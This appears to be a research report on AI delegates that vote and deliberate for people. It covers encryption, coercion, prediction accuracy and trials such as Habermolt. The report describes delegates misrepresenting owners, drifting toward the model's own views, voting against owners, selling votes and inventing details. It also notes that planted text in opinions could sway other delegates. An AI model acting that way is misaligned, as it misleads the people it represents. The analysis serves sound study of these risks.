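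On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography with results that an internal Claude model had found. Three support the security of some lattice systems. The fourth presents a quantum algorithm for certain problems on lattices with extra structure, and its running time grows much more slowly than exponentially. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that this attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the US standards for key exchange and digital signatures. The panel expects the attack to improve but advises organisations to continue moving to post-quantum cryptography. NIST said on 3 December that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

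The same week, US officials urged a faster switch because of separate, unpublished discoveries about cryptography now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). They saw no "immediate and widespread threat". It is not publicly known whether those discoveries affect the encryption in voting systems.

ML-KEM can protect a ballot on its way to a server, but it doesn't provide the encrypted addition or mixing that a verifiable count needs. Researchers have proposed lattice-based voting schemes that do. Many of these use structured lattices for speed, so it seems designers should recheck them against the new algorithm. The panel's verdict on two standards doesn't show whether the voting schemes are secure against it.

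Some schemes avoid the problem by never publishing anything that a future computer could decrypt. In the three-owner example, the nurse's pair was (8, 18). The number 18 alone fits a yes with the random number 3 and a no with the random number 8, so no amount of computing can reveal which one she meant. *Multi-Authority Secret-Ballot Elections with Linear Work*, by Cramer, Franklin and colleagues, used a secret-sharing scheme based on commitments of this kind in the 1990s. Someone who later broke the mathematics could forge a new proof, as in the Swiss case, but by then the election would be over. But the trustees still need the information that opens the commitments, and anyone who recorded it in transit might decrypt it later. Estonia limits the risk by keeping the ballots off public boards and deleting them after the period for complaints.

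### Adding a delegate

None of this election research covers AI delegates, so applying it to them requires inference. The most obvious difference is that a human voter can forget, lie or say nothing, while a delegate has a memory and probably a log. Suppose the nurse gives her manager a fake credential. If he can open her delegate, he may find the real credential, a record of two ballots, or a note that she wants the assistant to offer no moral judgment. To protect her, the delegate would have to hide its records and deceive him, even though he is using her phone and password and the software cannot tell him from her.

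Deleting the log after every vote would help protect the nurse from the manager, but would leave her with less evidence if the delegate had misreported her views. The manager could still make a good guess at each report from the memory, so randomised response would no longer give the nurse deniability.

Someone who controls a voter's delegate doesn't need to give her orders. He can edit the delegate's memory or add an instruction, and it will report his views under her name. This is the simulation attack again, except that one change could affect every later vote. Estonia's defence works because the voter can cast the final vote. A delegate that someone else controls could vote again within seconds of any correction she made, unless her own vote automatically outranked the delegate's, as a paper ballot outranks an electronic one in Estonia. She would also need a safe place to cast that vote.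 People may visit a polling station every year or two, but few would go often enough to answer twenty questions a month about a chatbot.

The danger depends on who controls the device or the delegate. A relative who shares the nurse's tablet can usually interfere with only a few people. An employer that issues phones and manages their software could interfere with a whole workforce, and could require staff to install a particular delegate as a condition of the job. A provider that hosts delegates may hold the memories and credentials of millions of owners, and could change their votes without threatening anyone. End-to-end verification helps against the provider only if owners check their ballots on devices it doesn't control. Checking one ballot in ten would be enough to expose widespread tampering with the encryption, but not a provider that made its delegates interpret their owners slightly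 differently, because each ballot would still match what the delegate had decided to report.

Coercers in an election want to control the vote, and cryptographers have designed defences against that. With a delegate, coercers may instead want to know what a person believes. A devout parent may not care how a company tunes its model, but care very much what the nurse believes about assisted dying. Even a perfect voting protocol would not stop that parent from reading the interview.

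## Prediction tests: does a delegate vote as its owner would?

Even a fully verifiable vote count can't show whether a delegate voted as its owner would have. To measure how often delegates do, researchers hold back some of a person's answers, have a model predict them from the other information it has about that person, and count the matches.

### What to compare a score with

Suppose the nurse answers twenty yes-or-no questions about the assistant. Her delegate is given ten of the answers, predicts the other ten, and gets eight right. Random guessing would get about five right. But if 80% of owners give the popular answer to each question, a delegate that always picks the popular answer, without using any information about her, would also get about eight right on average.

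People are not perfectly consistent either. If the nurse answers the same ten questions two weeks later and repeats nine of her answers, we shouldn't expect her delegate to match much more than nine. Some researchers therefore divide a delegate's score by the person's own consistency. Dividing 80% by 90% gives her delegate a score of 89%. Depending on the measure, the same delegate is 80% accurate, 89% accurate, or no better than a guess based on what most people think.

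In the best-known study in this field, Park and colleagues built agents from two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans and tested them on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American opinion. The agents reproduced people's answers 85% as often as the people reproduced their own. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) notes that agents built from demographic facts alone reached about 70% on the same scale, so the interviews added about 15 points.

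### More than a party label

For political questions, assuming that everyone agrees with their own side is a tougher baseline than chance. Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, tested models against this baseline with data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. A website had shown visitors pairs of proposals from the programmes of Lula and Bolsonaro and asked which they preferred. The data covered 8,719 choices by 267 people among 67 proposals.

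The researchers fine-tuned six language models on the choices of half the participants. The models then predicted the other half's choices from a short profile that included age, education, location and political orientation. The best model was right 77% of the time and three others about 70%, compared with 50% for random guessing. In 21 of 24 comparisons, the models were more accurate than the rule that left-wing people always choose Lula's proposals and conservatives always choose Bolsonaro's. They were also right 65% to 77% of the time when both proposals came from the same candidate, a case in which that rule can't make a prediction.

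But the models had no information about how the people in the second half had chosen. They would have made identical predictions for two left-wing graduates of the same age, sex and city, so the experiment shows how well a person's profile alone can predict their choices. In a separate test, Gudiño and colleagues also gave a model some of each person's own choices, which improved its estimate of the whole group's ranking by more than profiles alone did.

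Some of the models also gave unstable answers. Swapping the order of the two proposals could change a model's choice more than 30% of the time.

### Five hundred answers about one person

A delegate is supposed to have much more information about its owner than a profile contains. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui et al., 2025) measured how much that extra information improves predictions on new questions. It used "digital twins" of people who had already answered more than 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic choices. In an earlier test, the twins' answers were right 72% of the time, or 88% after adjusting for how consistently people repeat their own answers, but that test had no demographic baseline.

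Peng and colleagues invited the same people back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part. The studies covered 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation. Accuracy is one minus the average gap between the twin's answer and the human's, as a share of the scale's range. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when its human answered 5 scores 0.83. Correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers than other people had twins that gave higher answers than other twins.

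| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Giving the model the 500 answers as well as the 14 demographic facts improved the correlation, but did not improve accuracy by more than chance could explain. Peng and colleagues explain the difference with the example of two people of similar background who rate themselves 2 and 4. Demographic twins might answer 3 for both, while full twins might answer 3 and 5. Both kinds of twin are one point off for each person, but only the full twins put the two people in the right order.

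Park and colleagues had reported a much higher correlation, but they calculated it across questions for each person. That method rewards a model for predicting which statements are more popular. An organiser who wants to know which owners favour a policy needs the correlation across people.

The results don't transfer directly to the nurse's delegate. Her delegate would have an easier task, because it would interview her about assisted dying and then vote on the same subject, whereas the twins learned from general tests and were then tested on unrelated subjects. But correlations were lower than average for political questions and for questions where one answer is more socially acceptable, and many questions about how a chatbot should behave fit both descriptions.

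Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but the older GPT-4.1 still gave the best overall results, with a correlation of 0.23. A model's general ability therefore does not seem to be the main obstacle to accurate prediction, though much stronger models have appeared since and the figures may be out of date.

### Ten votes held back

*Training AI to Govern for Us* (Hall, Fleming and Mayhew, 2026) reports the test closest to the delegate proposal, and one of the smallest. Thirty students in a Stanford class each trained an agent to vote for them. The week before, they had voted on ten real shareholder proposals without knowing that their votes would later serve as a test. Each student then talked to an agent about how they vote. The system saved the student's answers in a file and gave that file to a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which voted on the student's behalf.

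On average, the agents matched their students on 62% of the votes. Two agents matched on all ten votes. One of their students had noticed that her agent kept asking about subjects she had already covered, and told it to ask ten questions that would be really hard for her. The other answered only a few questions but had the agent argue with him.

Hall and colleagues calculate that if the agents had voted by coin toss, the odds of two perfect scores would be 1 in 4,600. But the agents did better than chance on average. If every agent had a 62% chance of getting each vote right, at least two in a class of thirty would get perfect scores about once in 40 classes. That is still unusual, and some agents were probably better than others, but two cases are too few to show that hard questions or arguments made the difference. Hall and colleagues want to repeat the test.

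Nobody checked how often the students would have voted the same way a week later. An hour of argument with an agent can change a person's mind, and the test would count the agent as wrong if it reported the new view. Some students did not know what they thought about many of the issues. Sometimes the agent suggested a principle that felt right to them, but at other times it felt more as if the agent was thinking for them.

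### Matching the result instead of the person

A delegate might not need to copy its owner exactly. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) defines a good representative as one that leads to the same group outcome as its owner would. It may use different words, as long as everyone values the final decision as much as they would have if the owner had taken part. The formal definition takes the worst case over a class of decision procedures, so a representative that works under only one of them fails.

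Jarrett and colleagues trained language models to write participants' criticisms of draft consensus statements. Their data came from 2,290 people in Britain, who had discussed political questions in groups of three to five while a language model drafted the statements. When the researchers replaced one person's criticism with a model's, the final statement changed little, even if the model was untrained. They think the drafting model tended to ignore unusual criticisms. When they replaced everyone's criticisms, training made a clear difference, and the trained models caused little or no loss in predicted agreement. Another model predicted this agreement, and the researchers say people should check its predictions.

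The first of these results shows a weakness in the definition. In a vote among 10,000 owners, the nurse's delegate, like almost any other, could report the opposite of its owner's view without changing the outcome, and so would pass. A delegate that never mentions its owner's unusual opinion also passes if the procedure ignores unusual opinions. The measure is therefore more useful for judging all the delegates together than for deciding whether the nurse should trust hers.

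*The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework*, from the Collective Intelligence Project, describes tests on groups that have a similar limitation. A model sees some of a group's past answers and predicts the percentages for a new question, such as how many young women in US cities accept emotional bonds with chatbots. If the model correctly predicted a 60:40 split and delegates voted yes or no at random in those proportions, the total would be about right, but delegates would match their owners only 52% of the time on average. The organisation also proposes a "Volitional Turing Test" for individuals, in which people would try to tell their agent's choices from their own.

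The voting rule also affects how much individual errors matter. *Generative AI voting* (Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras, 2024; final version 2026) simulated more than 50,000 AI voters in 363 real elections. The study gave six language models the traits of real voters and counted how often human and AI agreed about which of two options should rank higher. Agreement averaged 84.5% in US national elections, probably in large part because the models knew the voters' politics. It averaged 5.7% in a 2023 vote on how to spend public money in the Swiss town of Aarau, where voters had many projects to choose from, and was 28% in a survey before that vote.

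In Aarau, the overall results of human and AI voters matched much more closely than their individual ballots did. The researchers compared two proportional rules with a rule that funds the most popular projects until the money runs out. One of the proportional rules, the method of equal shares, gives each voter an equal part of the budget to spend on projects they voted for. Under the proportional rules, human and AI results agreed about 70% of the time, which was 31.6% higher than under the popularity rule. The advantage fell to 22.8% when the researchers compared equal numbers of winning projects.

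This finding is less reassuring than it sounds because, as Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge, equal shares is very stable, since cheap projects need few supporters to win. When 80% of the voters stayed away, 84% of the winners remained the same. If losing most of the votes barely changes the result, many mistakes in the votes will not show up in it either. A vote on a chatbot's behaviour also has no budget to divide, so the finding may not carry over to it.

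The same study found that the format of the ballot affected the models far more than it affected people. When the researchers asked for the same preferences in different ways, such as by approving projects or giving them points, people's choices were consistent 97% of the time, compared with 71% to 76% for four of the models. The nurse's delegate might therefore report one view in a ranking and another in a yes-or-no vote, even though she had not changed her mind.

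### Telling a delegate or showing it

An owner can describe her values to a delegate or let it learn from her past choices. Economists call these stated and revealed preferences. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared the two in an experiment where 267 Americans chose between gambles for real money. Each person made 13 choices, wrote instructions for an AI agent, and then made 13 new choices. Claude Opus 4.5 predicted the new choices correctly 74% of the time from the first 13 choices and 71% of the time from the instructions.

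Just two of a person's past choices were as informative as their written instructions. Instructions that an AI wrote after facing the same task worked about as well as the choices, which suggests that people had trouble putting their preferences into words. These are averages, and individual results varied widely. Choices worked better for about half of the people, instructions for a quarter, and both worked equally well for the rest. The main results were similar with GPT-5.4.

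Ellis and Huang tested only gambles, a narrow subject in which two choices may reveal most of a person's taste for risk. The nurse's view of assisted dying depends on the patient, the law and the wording of the question, so a few choices may not be enough to predict it. If a few choices are enough for values too, her delegate could store much less about her, which would leave less to steal.

When asked which of the two agents should decide for them, people picked the more accurate one no more often than chance would predict. This is a problem for any system that relies on owners to notice when their delegates are wrong.

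In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) worked with 12 people in the UK to build agents for decisions about home energy. Participants filled in a survey, corrected the agent's description of them, and tried out the agent in an interview. Most came to feel that it represented them well, and some thought it put their preferences better than they could. Participants and agents then separately answered questions about five situations, such as when to charge an electric car. Agreement between them was mixed, and the agents' answers were more like one another, more decisive and more abstract than the participants' answers.

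Fell calls participation an "overtrust engine" because helping to make an agent leads people to trust it and makes its errors harder to see. The study's twelve participants are too few to show how common this is, and there was no comparison group whose agents were built without their help. Few people have firm views on home energy, so an agent may also shape a preference while appearing to discover it. The same could happen to the nurse, in which case her approval of the interview summary would be weak evidence that the summary is right.

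### What the owner would say, or what would serve her

All these tests treat the owner's answer as correct. That suits a delegate in the mirroring role, but a delegate in the trustee role may have good reason to vote differently. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when it does by having four models vote in both roles on behalf of 100 American voters that GPT-4o had invented.

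In the mirroring role, a model predicted how the voter would vote. In the trustee role, it estimated how much a yes and a no would benefit the voter in the short and long term. In one version, the researchers combined these scores as

$$U=\alpha\,u_{\text{short}}+(1-\alpha)\,u_{\text{long}}$$

and chose the option with the higher total. Suppose a yes scores 40 in the short term and 80 in the long term, and a no scores 60 and 50. If both periods count equally, yes wins by 60 to 55. If the short term has 80% of the weight, no wins by 58 to 48.

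The scores come from the model, so its own opinions can affect them. To measure this, Fulay and colleagues asked each model for its default vote, with no voter in mind. On policies where experts disagree, Claude Sonnet's votes matched its default 57% of the time in the mirroring role and 72% in the trustee role, with most of the weight on the long term. GPT-4o's match rate rose from 63% to 83%, and the other two models' rates also rose. Average support for more immigration went from 59% to 92%. The changes were largest for Republican and low-income voters.

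On subjects where experts largely agree, such as vaccination and carbon emissions, the trustee votes moved closer to the experts' views. Every model's default already agreed with the experts on those policies, so the experiment doesn't show whether the shift came from better judgment about a voter's interests or from the same pull towards the default.

Because the voters were invented, no real person could say whether a trustee vote was in their interest. The models are also old, and newer ones may lean less or in another direction. Still, the experiment shows why it would be risky to let the delegate's provider choose its role. There is no expert consensus on assisted dying for a trustee to follow, so a delegate that decided what was best for the nurse could easily end up voting the way its model already leaned.

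### Errors that all delegates share

An error rate alone doesn't show how far off a group's result will be. Suppose 6,000 of 10,000 owners support a measure to have the assistant withhold its moral opinion, and each delegate has a 25% chance of voting the wrong way, independently of the others. About 1,500 supporters are counted as opponents and about 1,000 opponents as supporters, so the measure gets around 5,500 votes instead of 6,000. Chance rarely moves that total by more than 90 or so, so the measure almost always keeps its majority.

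Now suppose the delegates share a bias against the measure. They report every opponent correctly but misreport one supporter in four. They make 1,500 mistakes instead of 2,500, so they are 85% accurate instead of 75%, but the measure gets 4,500 votes and fails.

More delegates don't help. If each one's answer on a scale is off by a shared amount $b$ plus a random amount with a typical size of $s$, the expected squared error of the average over $n$ delegates is

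$$b^2+\frac{s^2}{n}$$

Adding delegates shrinks only the second term. In Peng and colleagues' studies, the twins' average answer differed from the people's by 0.35 standard deviations on a typical question. They calculate that the average of all the twins is therefore about as accurate as the average answer of ten people chosen at random.

*Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) shows both random error and bias in the same data. A language model recommended a party to each of 6,022 people twice. About 15% of them got a different party the second time. These random changes cancelled out, so the party totals were practically identical, but the model's lean towards certain parties remained.

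Using models from several companies might reduce a shared lean, but little evidence so far suggests that it does. In the Brazilian study, the majority prediction of several models did no better than a single model's prediction. Fulay and colleagues tested four models from two companies, and on contested policies the models' defaults tended to be more liberal than conservative.

People whose views are furthest from a model's predictions lose the most. Peng and colleagues' twins were more accurate for people with more education and income, and for those with moderate politics and moderate religious attendance. The Brazilian models did better for liberals and college graduates. The twins' answers also varied less than the people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, so unusual opinions tended to disappear. In the earlier example of the small church, the 50 members' delegates might report something close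 to the general view, and no change to the privacy settings would correct that.

The twins also favored technology more than the people they represented did. They were more accepting of hiring algorithms and saw targeted advertising as less of an intrusion on privacy. This bias matters because delegates would be voting on how an AI model should behave. Its size is unknown, unlike that of privacy noise, so the aggregator can't correct for it.

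## Trials in which delegates deliberated with one another

In the prediction tests, each delegate answered alone. A delegate in a deliberation also has to read what other delegates write, argue its owner's case and decide when to concede, so it can represent its owner poorly even if it predicts her views accurately. In 2026, researchers tested deliberation between delegates on a public website, in an experiment with 746 people, and in a Stanford classroom.

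### How Habermolt reaches a statement

By May 2026 Habermolt had 159 delegates, which had written 2,404 opinions in 140 deliberations. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *HABERMOLT*, describe a process with five steps:

1. The delegate interviews its owner and saves whatever it judges worth keeping in its memory, which it uses in every deliberation.
2. When it joins a deliberation, it writes an opinion of two to four sentences on the owner's behalf.
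3. It can read all the other opinions, and it may propose a candidate statement that the whole group could support.
4. It ranks the candidate statements from best to worst.
5. The platform combines the rankings by the Schulze method and shows the winner as the group's consensus.

An owner can send her delegate to a particular deliberation, and it first interviews her about the topic. Otherwise, at intervals she has chosen, the delegate looks through the open deliberations and joins those where it judges that it has enough information to represent her. Because it does this without her, she may be unaware of most of its activity.

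The Schulze method resolves cases where majority preferences contradict one another. Suppose nine delegates rank three statements on how the assistant should answer questions about assisted dying: state only the law (Law), set out the arguments on both sides (Arguments), or refer the user to a doctor (Doctor).

| Delegates | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Law | Arguments | Doctor |
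| 3 | Arguments | Doctor | Law |
| 2 | Doctor | Law | Arguments |

Law beats Arguments by 6 to 3, Arguments beats Doctor by 7 to 2, and Doctor beats Law by 5 to 4, so every statement loses to another. The method rates each chain of majorities by its smallest majority. The strongest chain from Law to Doctor runs through Arguments and has a strength of 6. The strongest chain back is the direct contest, with a strength of 5, so Law ranks above Doctor. Law also ranks above Arguments, again by 6 to 5, and wins.

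Habermolt's deliberations have no rounds and stay open until their creator closes them. The platform places each new statement in the middle of every existing ranking, and delegates can move it up or down later. Delegates never reply to one another directly, so the process is closer to an ongoing vote on statements than to a conversation.

### Opinions that sound alike

Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions within each deliberation were. They used a model to turn each opinion into a list of numbers, then compared the lists using cosine similarity, which is higher when the opinions are more alike.

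| How the delegate produced the opinion | Average similarity | Opinions |
|---|---|---|
| From memory, without the owner | 0.745 | 766 |
| On the owner's own system, outside Habermolt | 0.747 | 107 |
| After an interview on the topic | 0.649 | 33 |

Only 33 opinions followed an interview on the topic, and owners who sit for one may already have more distinctive views. In one deliberation, though, 36 of the 54 opinions written without the owner opened with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is". Almost all the delegates had a substantial memory to draw on. Habermolt instructs delegates to put a clear claim in the first sentence, which probably contributed to the repetition. But delegates that ran elsewhere, and could use other models and instructions, wrote opinions that were just as similar overall.

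The instructions also tell a delegate to say so when the memory gives no clear signal on a topic. Low and colleagues suspect that delegates were expressing the model's default view instead, though they could not isolate the cause. Opinions based on longer memories were slightly more like the others (a correlation of 0.15). If that holds generally, the nurse could tell her delegate much more about herself, and so expose more in a leak, without getting a more distinctive opinion. These results don't measure fidelity directly, because nobody asked the owners what they would have written.

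The winning statements tended to be vague. Low and colleagues compared Habermolt's method with nine others on ten deliberations. Two AI models judged how well each statement represented the delegates' owners and how easily an official could act on it. On a scale from 1 (a pure principle) to 5 (a drafted policy), Habermolt's statements scored 2.2 with one judge and 1.5 with the other. Statements from a single model that read all the opinions and was told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9.

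Low and colleagues conclude that a statement can't be both widely representative and specific, but the judges' ratings differed on how large that trade-off was. Each judge compared the statements with those of a model that had summarised the majority view. The judge from OpenAI rated Habermolt's statement as more representative 62% of the time and the specific one 26% of the time. For the judge from Anthropic, the figures were 93% and 87%. A vague statement would be of little use to the developer in the nurse's case. Few people would object to "The assistant should treat questions about assisted dying with care", but it leaves open whether the assistant should give a moral verdict.

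### Owners who never look

Owners on Habermolt can edit anything their delegates have written, and the platform then recalculates the result. Of the 91 people whose Habermolt-hosted delegates had submitted an opinion, only 8 had revised an opinion. Every week, the platform emails each owner about the delegate's action that a model rates as most likely to misrepresent them. The model checks the action against the delegate's memory, so it would probably miss a mistake in the memory.

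Owners explained only a few of their corrections. Some of these softened claims, for example by calling AI "supporting" rather than "essential" infrastructure. Others added a consideration that the delegate had left out, and one owner could not understand the opinion at all. Owners may have had to restore qualifications because Habermolt forbids its delegates to hedge or present both sides. In one case, the delegate conceded an owner's historical point about Soviet central planning but kept the conclusion that the point was meant to undermine, and the owner gave up.

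Most corrections also changed the delegate's memory. This affected its later opinions but not those it had already submitted elsewhere, so if the delegate had been active, the nurse could have dozens of old errors to find and fix one by one.

Low and Duys think that when a deliberation won't change anything, people don't bother to check. That is plausible, so a vote with real consequences might get more attention. But a vote on how a chatbot should answer may seem just as remote to most owners, especially if there are twenty such votes a month.

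### Longer messages, more influence

*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, put delegates in group chats of five. In each round, every delegate sent one message, and then a separate model, the Policy Writer, revised a draft policy.

The researchers began with simulated people, whose delegates had to agree on rules for swarms of AI agents. The delegates agreed too easily. All 1,000 discussions ended after five rounds, the earliest point allowed, and 916 of the policies required human approval for some kind of action. The researchers therefore switched to having delegates divide a budget among four priorities, where more money for one means less for another. On AI and privacy, for instance, the priorities were consent, limits on government surveillance, collecting less data,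 and people's ownership of their data.

They measured a delegate's influence by how close the final budget came to the one its simulated owner wanted. If the owner wanted to give priority $i$ a share of $p_i$ percent and the group gave it $g_i$ percent, the similarity is

$$100-\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{4}|p_i-g_i|$$

An owner who wanted 40, 30, 20 and 10 and got 30, 30, 20 and 20 would have a similarity of 90.

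Anthis and colleagues randomly varied the delegates' instructions, speaking order and underlying models in 5,947 discussions. Delegates gained influence if their owners told them to write longer messages, be less cooperative, or state the exact percentages they wanted. They also gained influence by speaking later in each round. Claude Opus 5 had more influence than the other four models, and Mistral Large had less. Whether a delegate argued from logic or from emotion made no significant difference.

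The researchers repeated the experiment with five Google Gemini models. The table shows the effect sizes for that version. The first two rows extend the reported rates over the full range tested.

| Change | Gain in similarity, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Aiming for 100 words per message instead of 5 | 3.4 |
| A cooperativeness score of 1 instead of 10 | 3.1 |
| Stating the owner's exact percentages instead of no numbers | 2.5 |
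| Demanding more than the owner wants instead of stating no numbers | 2.1 |
| Speaking fifth instead of first | 1.8 |

On average, a group's final budget was 6.2 points closer to an owner's wishes when the owner had a delegate in the group than when they did not. Going from very short to long messages therefore had more than half the effect of having a delegate.

The results on exaggeration are a little reassuring. Exaggerating helps under a plain average, but here delegates that demanded more than their owners wanted did worse than those that gave honest numbers in the main experiment, and about the same in the Gemini version. A wordy or stubborn delegate, though, doesn't have to lie, and it has a real owner, so neither a check for malformed votes nor proof of personhood would stop it. If the nurse tells her delegate to be brief and polite, she loses influence to owners who tell theirs to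 be wordy and impolite.

Once everyone knew about these tactics, they could all use them. That might cancel out the advantage, but also make discussions long and bad-tempered. Anthis and colleagues suggest limiting how often each delegate may speak, but haven't tested this.

### What people thought of being represented

For the preregistered part of the study, Anthis and colleagues recruited people online with quotas matched to the US population, and analysed the answers of 746. Each person went through three processes in random order, each time on a different topic:

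- In direct discussion, the participant joined the group chat in person.
- With a delegate, the participant answered three questions in an interview, and the delegate then took part in the chat.
- With a single AI, the Policy Writer interviewed the participant and wrote the budget alone.

All the other members of the group were AI agents playing invented people. Direct discussion therefore meant one human talking to machines.

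On average, participants rated direct discussion 7.6 out of 10, delegates 6.9 and the single AI 6.1. Anthis and colleagues also report that delegates closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion. This figure comes from a questionnaire that participants filled in after each process, on which delegates scored 0.26 standard deviations above the single AI and direct discussion scored 0.38 above it (0.26 / 0.38 = 68%). The same calculation on the study's other measures gives quite different percentages.

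| Measure | Delegate's lead over the single AI | Direct discussion's lead | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction questionnaire | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
| Final rating out of 10 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 58% |
| Ratings given during the process | 0.08 | 0.20 | 40% |
| Fairness questionnaire | 0.25 | 0.30 | 82% |

(The last percentage is the published one, and the rounded scores would give 83%.)

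Participants generally thought that their delegates had represented them accurately. This is weak evidence of actual accuracy, because people in the gambling experiment could not tell which of two agents predicted them better. Perceived accuracy also explained almost none of people's preference for speaking themselves, which suggests that accuracy isn't the only issue. One participant said they "had no agency in the discussion despite the short interview", and another felt that their delegate had been "steamrolled". However, some people found it hard to keep up with the bots in direct discussion.

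Compared with direct discussion, participants liked being represented more when their delegates were less cooperative. Participants therefore have reason to want a less cooperative delegate, both because it gets them more of what they want and because it is more satisfying to watch. Yet 80% of participants said they were at least moderately worried about people manipulating the process.

The study doesn't show how delegates compare with a discussion among people. Participants split about evenly when the researchers asked them to imagine choosing between the two.

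### Selling votes in a classroom

In *Training AI to Govern for Us*, the Stanford students put their agents into a simulated legislature a week after the agents had matched them on 62% of ten test votes. Each of the thirty agents received 100 tokens and voted on three shareholder proposals, the ones that had most divided the class in an earlier survey. The agents could make public statements and pay one another for votes. Once an agent accepted a deal, the software cast the vote as agreed, even if the agent later changed its position. The students could watch but not intervene.

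One agent sold its vote on the proposal that its student cared least about and spent the tokens on the other two. The student thought this was what a good legislator would have done for him. Hall and colleagues don't know whether the agent planned it or got lucky. Another agent voted against its student's preferences on every proposal and gave no clear reason. A third reversed its vote on the issue that mattered most to its student, who wondered whether she had told it what she believed but not how strongly. Many agents also paid other agents for votes that those agents already intended to cast.

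The class ran the legislature only once, with a small model, worthless tokens and no comparison group, so the trial is a demonstration rather than a measurement. It shows that an agent can have an accurate file on its owner and still vote against its owner's preferences in a group. The rules also removed every obstacle to vote buying. Votes were public, so a buyer could check them, and the software guaranteed delivery, much as secure hardware would in the hidden vote-buying schemes that Juels and others described.

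Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened* reports on a month-long gathering in California in June 2026, where residents created 82 AI personas with written values to divide $10,000 among community projects. Each persona judged the proposals separately and estimated how much good different amounts would do, and a program combined the estimates. The money went to projects such as a sauna, a trauma-imaging study and a hat made from recycled fishing nets. One owner said the persona voted "pretty much how I would have", but the organisers did not measure how well the personas matched their owners across the group. The system recorded the allocation without the owners confirming it first. Some of the personal agents at the gathering invented details about their owners.

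### What each trial exposed

None of the three groups of researchers reports using differential privacy or MPC.

| Trial | What other delegates could read | What the organisers' systems held |
|---|---|---|
| Habermolt | Every opinion in the deliberation | Memories, opinions and rankings |
| Google DeepMind study | Chat messages under aliases | Surveys, interviews and chats |
| Stanford legislature | Votes, public statements and deals | Preference files and reasoning logs |

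On Habermolt, a delegate preparing to propose a statement receives the full text of every opinion in the deliberation, so someone could plant text in an opinion to sway the delegates that read it. Product Hunt's *Habermolt* advertises private deliberations, which people join through a link, and closed communities for teams or groups of friends. These keep out strangers, but members can still read one another's opinions through their delegates. If the nurse's hospice set up such a community, her manager could connect his own delegate to the platform and read what hers had written about assisted dying.

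Owners' memories may be shared more widely than they expect. Delegates hosted by Habermolt run on a Google model, and every request to write an opinion, statement or ranking includes the owner's memory. To compare ways of producing a consensus, Low and colleagues also gave owners' memories and opinions from ten deliberations to models from OpenAI and Anthropic. However, Civic Tech Field Guide's *Habermolt* lists the site as a research experiment whose data will inform a paper.

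MPC would suit Habermolt's use of the Schulze method, which needs only totals for each pair of statements, as reward-model training does. But the platform recalculates the result whenever an owner makes a change, so comparing successive totals could reveal that change, as with the hospital tallies. MPC also would not protect the opinions, because other delegates have to read them.

In the Google DeepMind study, each participant's interview went only to their own delegate, and the other agents saw an alias and the chat messages. This is more private than the single-AI process, in which the Policy Writer read every interview. But an alias protects the nurse only if her delegate leaves out identifying facts, and the instructions allowed delegates to mention personal information such as a job. The same Google model also played every role in the human experiment, so the interviews were separated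 only within one system. Anthis and colleagues plan to release the data when the study is formally published.

The Stanford students stored their preference files in a shared class repository. During the simulation, a public screen showed the votes and deals, and each student could read their own agent's reasoning on a private screen. Hall's laboratory has separately experimented with secure hardware. Free Systems' *Things Are Getting Stranger* describes a demonstration in which three sealed AI agents had to commit to their predictions before seeing one another's, so that they could not copy each other. These agents represented no owners, but a similar arrangement could keep delegates' first opinions hidden until all had been submitted.

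### Do the owners still change their minds?

Many supporters of deliberation value it for its effects on participants. In *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens' capacities to deliberate?*, DemocracyNext, an institute that promotes citizens' assemblies, counts more than 1,000 such assemblies and similar bodies worldwide and cites growing evidence that they reduce polarisation and build trust. If the nurse's delegate deliberates in her place, she may never hear from someone whose relative felt pressured to die, and nobody hears from her in person what patients ask. Cosmos Institute raises the same worry about its own trial, noting that a person can be represented more while reading fewer proposals and taking less responsibility for the outcome.

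The best evidence so far comes from Anthis and colleagues, who asked participants to divide the budget before and after each process. Participants' answers moved by an average of 15.4 percentage points with direct discussion and 13.9 with a delegate. This difference is small, though unlikely to be due to chance. On its face, it suggests that delegation preserves about nine-tenths of the effect of direct discussion.

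That reading is too generous, because participants followed their delegates' discussions as they happened and rated the process after each round, whereas a Habermolt owner may not know that a deliberation took place. The study also had no group that answered the budget question twice without any deliberation in between. People who split 100 points among four unfamiliar priorities may well give different numbers a few minutes later even if they hear no arguments, so some of both shifts could be noise. It's also unclear from a shift of 14 points whether someone understood the issue better or just drifted towards the group's draft. The participants heard only from AI agents, so the experiment can't show what people lose by not meeting one another.

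A delegate may also change its position when its owner does not. In this study, the instructions let delegates adapt to good arguments, as long as they presented the new position as what the owner might think and did not claim that the owner had agreed. That moves them from the mirroring role towards the trustee role. If the nurse's delegate concedes a point that she would have disputed, the group records a change of opinion that did not happen.

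Habermolt records an owner's edit in the same way whether she changed her mind after reading the winning statement or corrected her delegate's mistake, so its records can't show how the deliberation affected owners. Low and colleagues suggest asking owners why they made the edit, and they treat the effect on owners as an open question.

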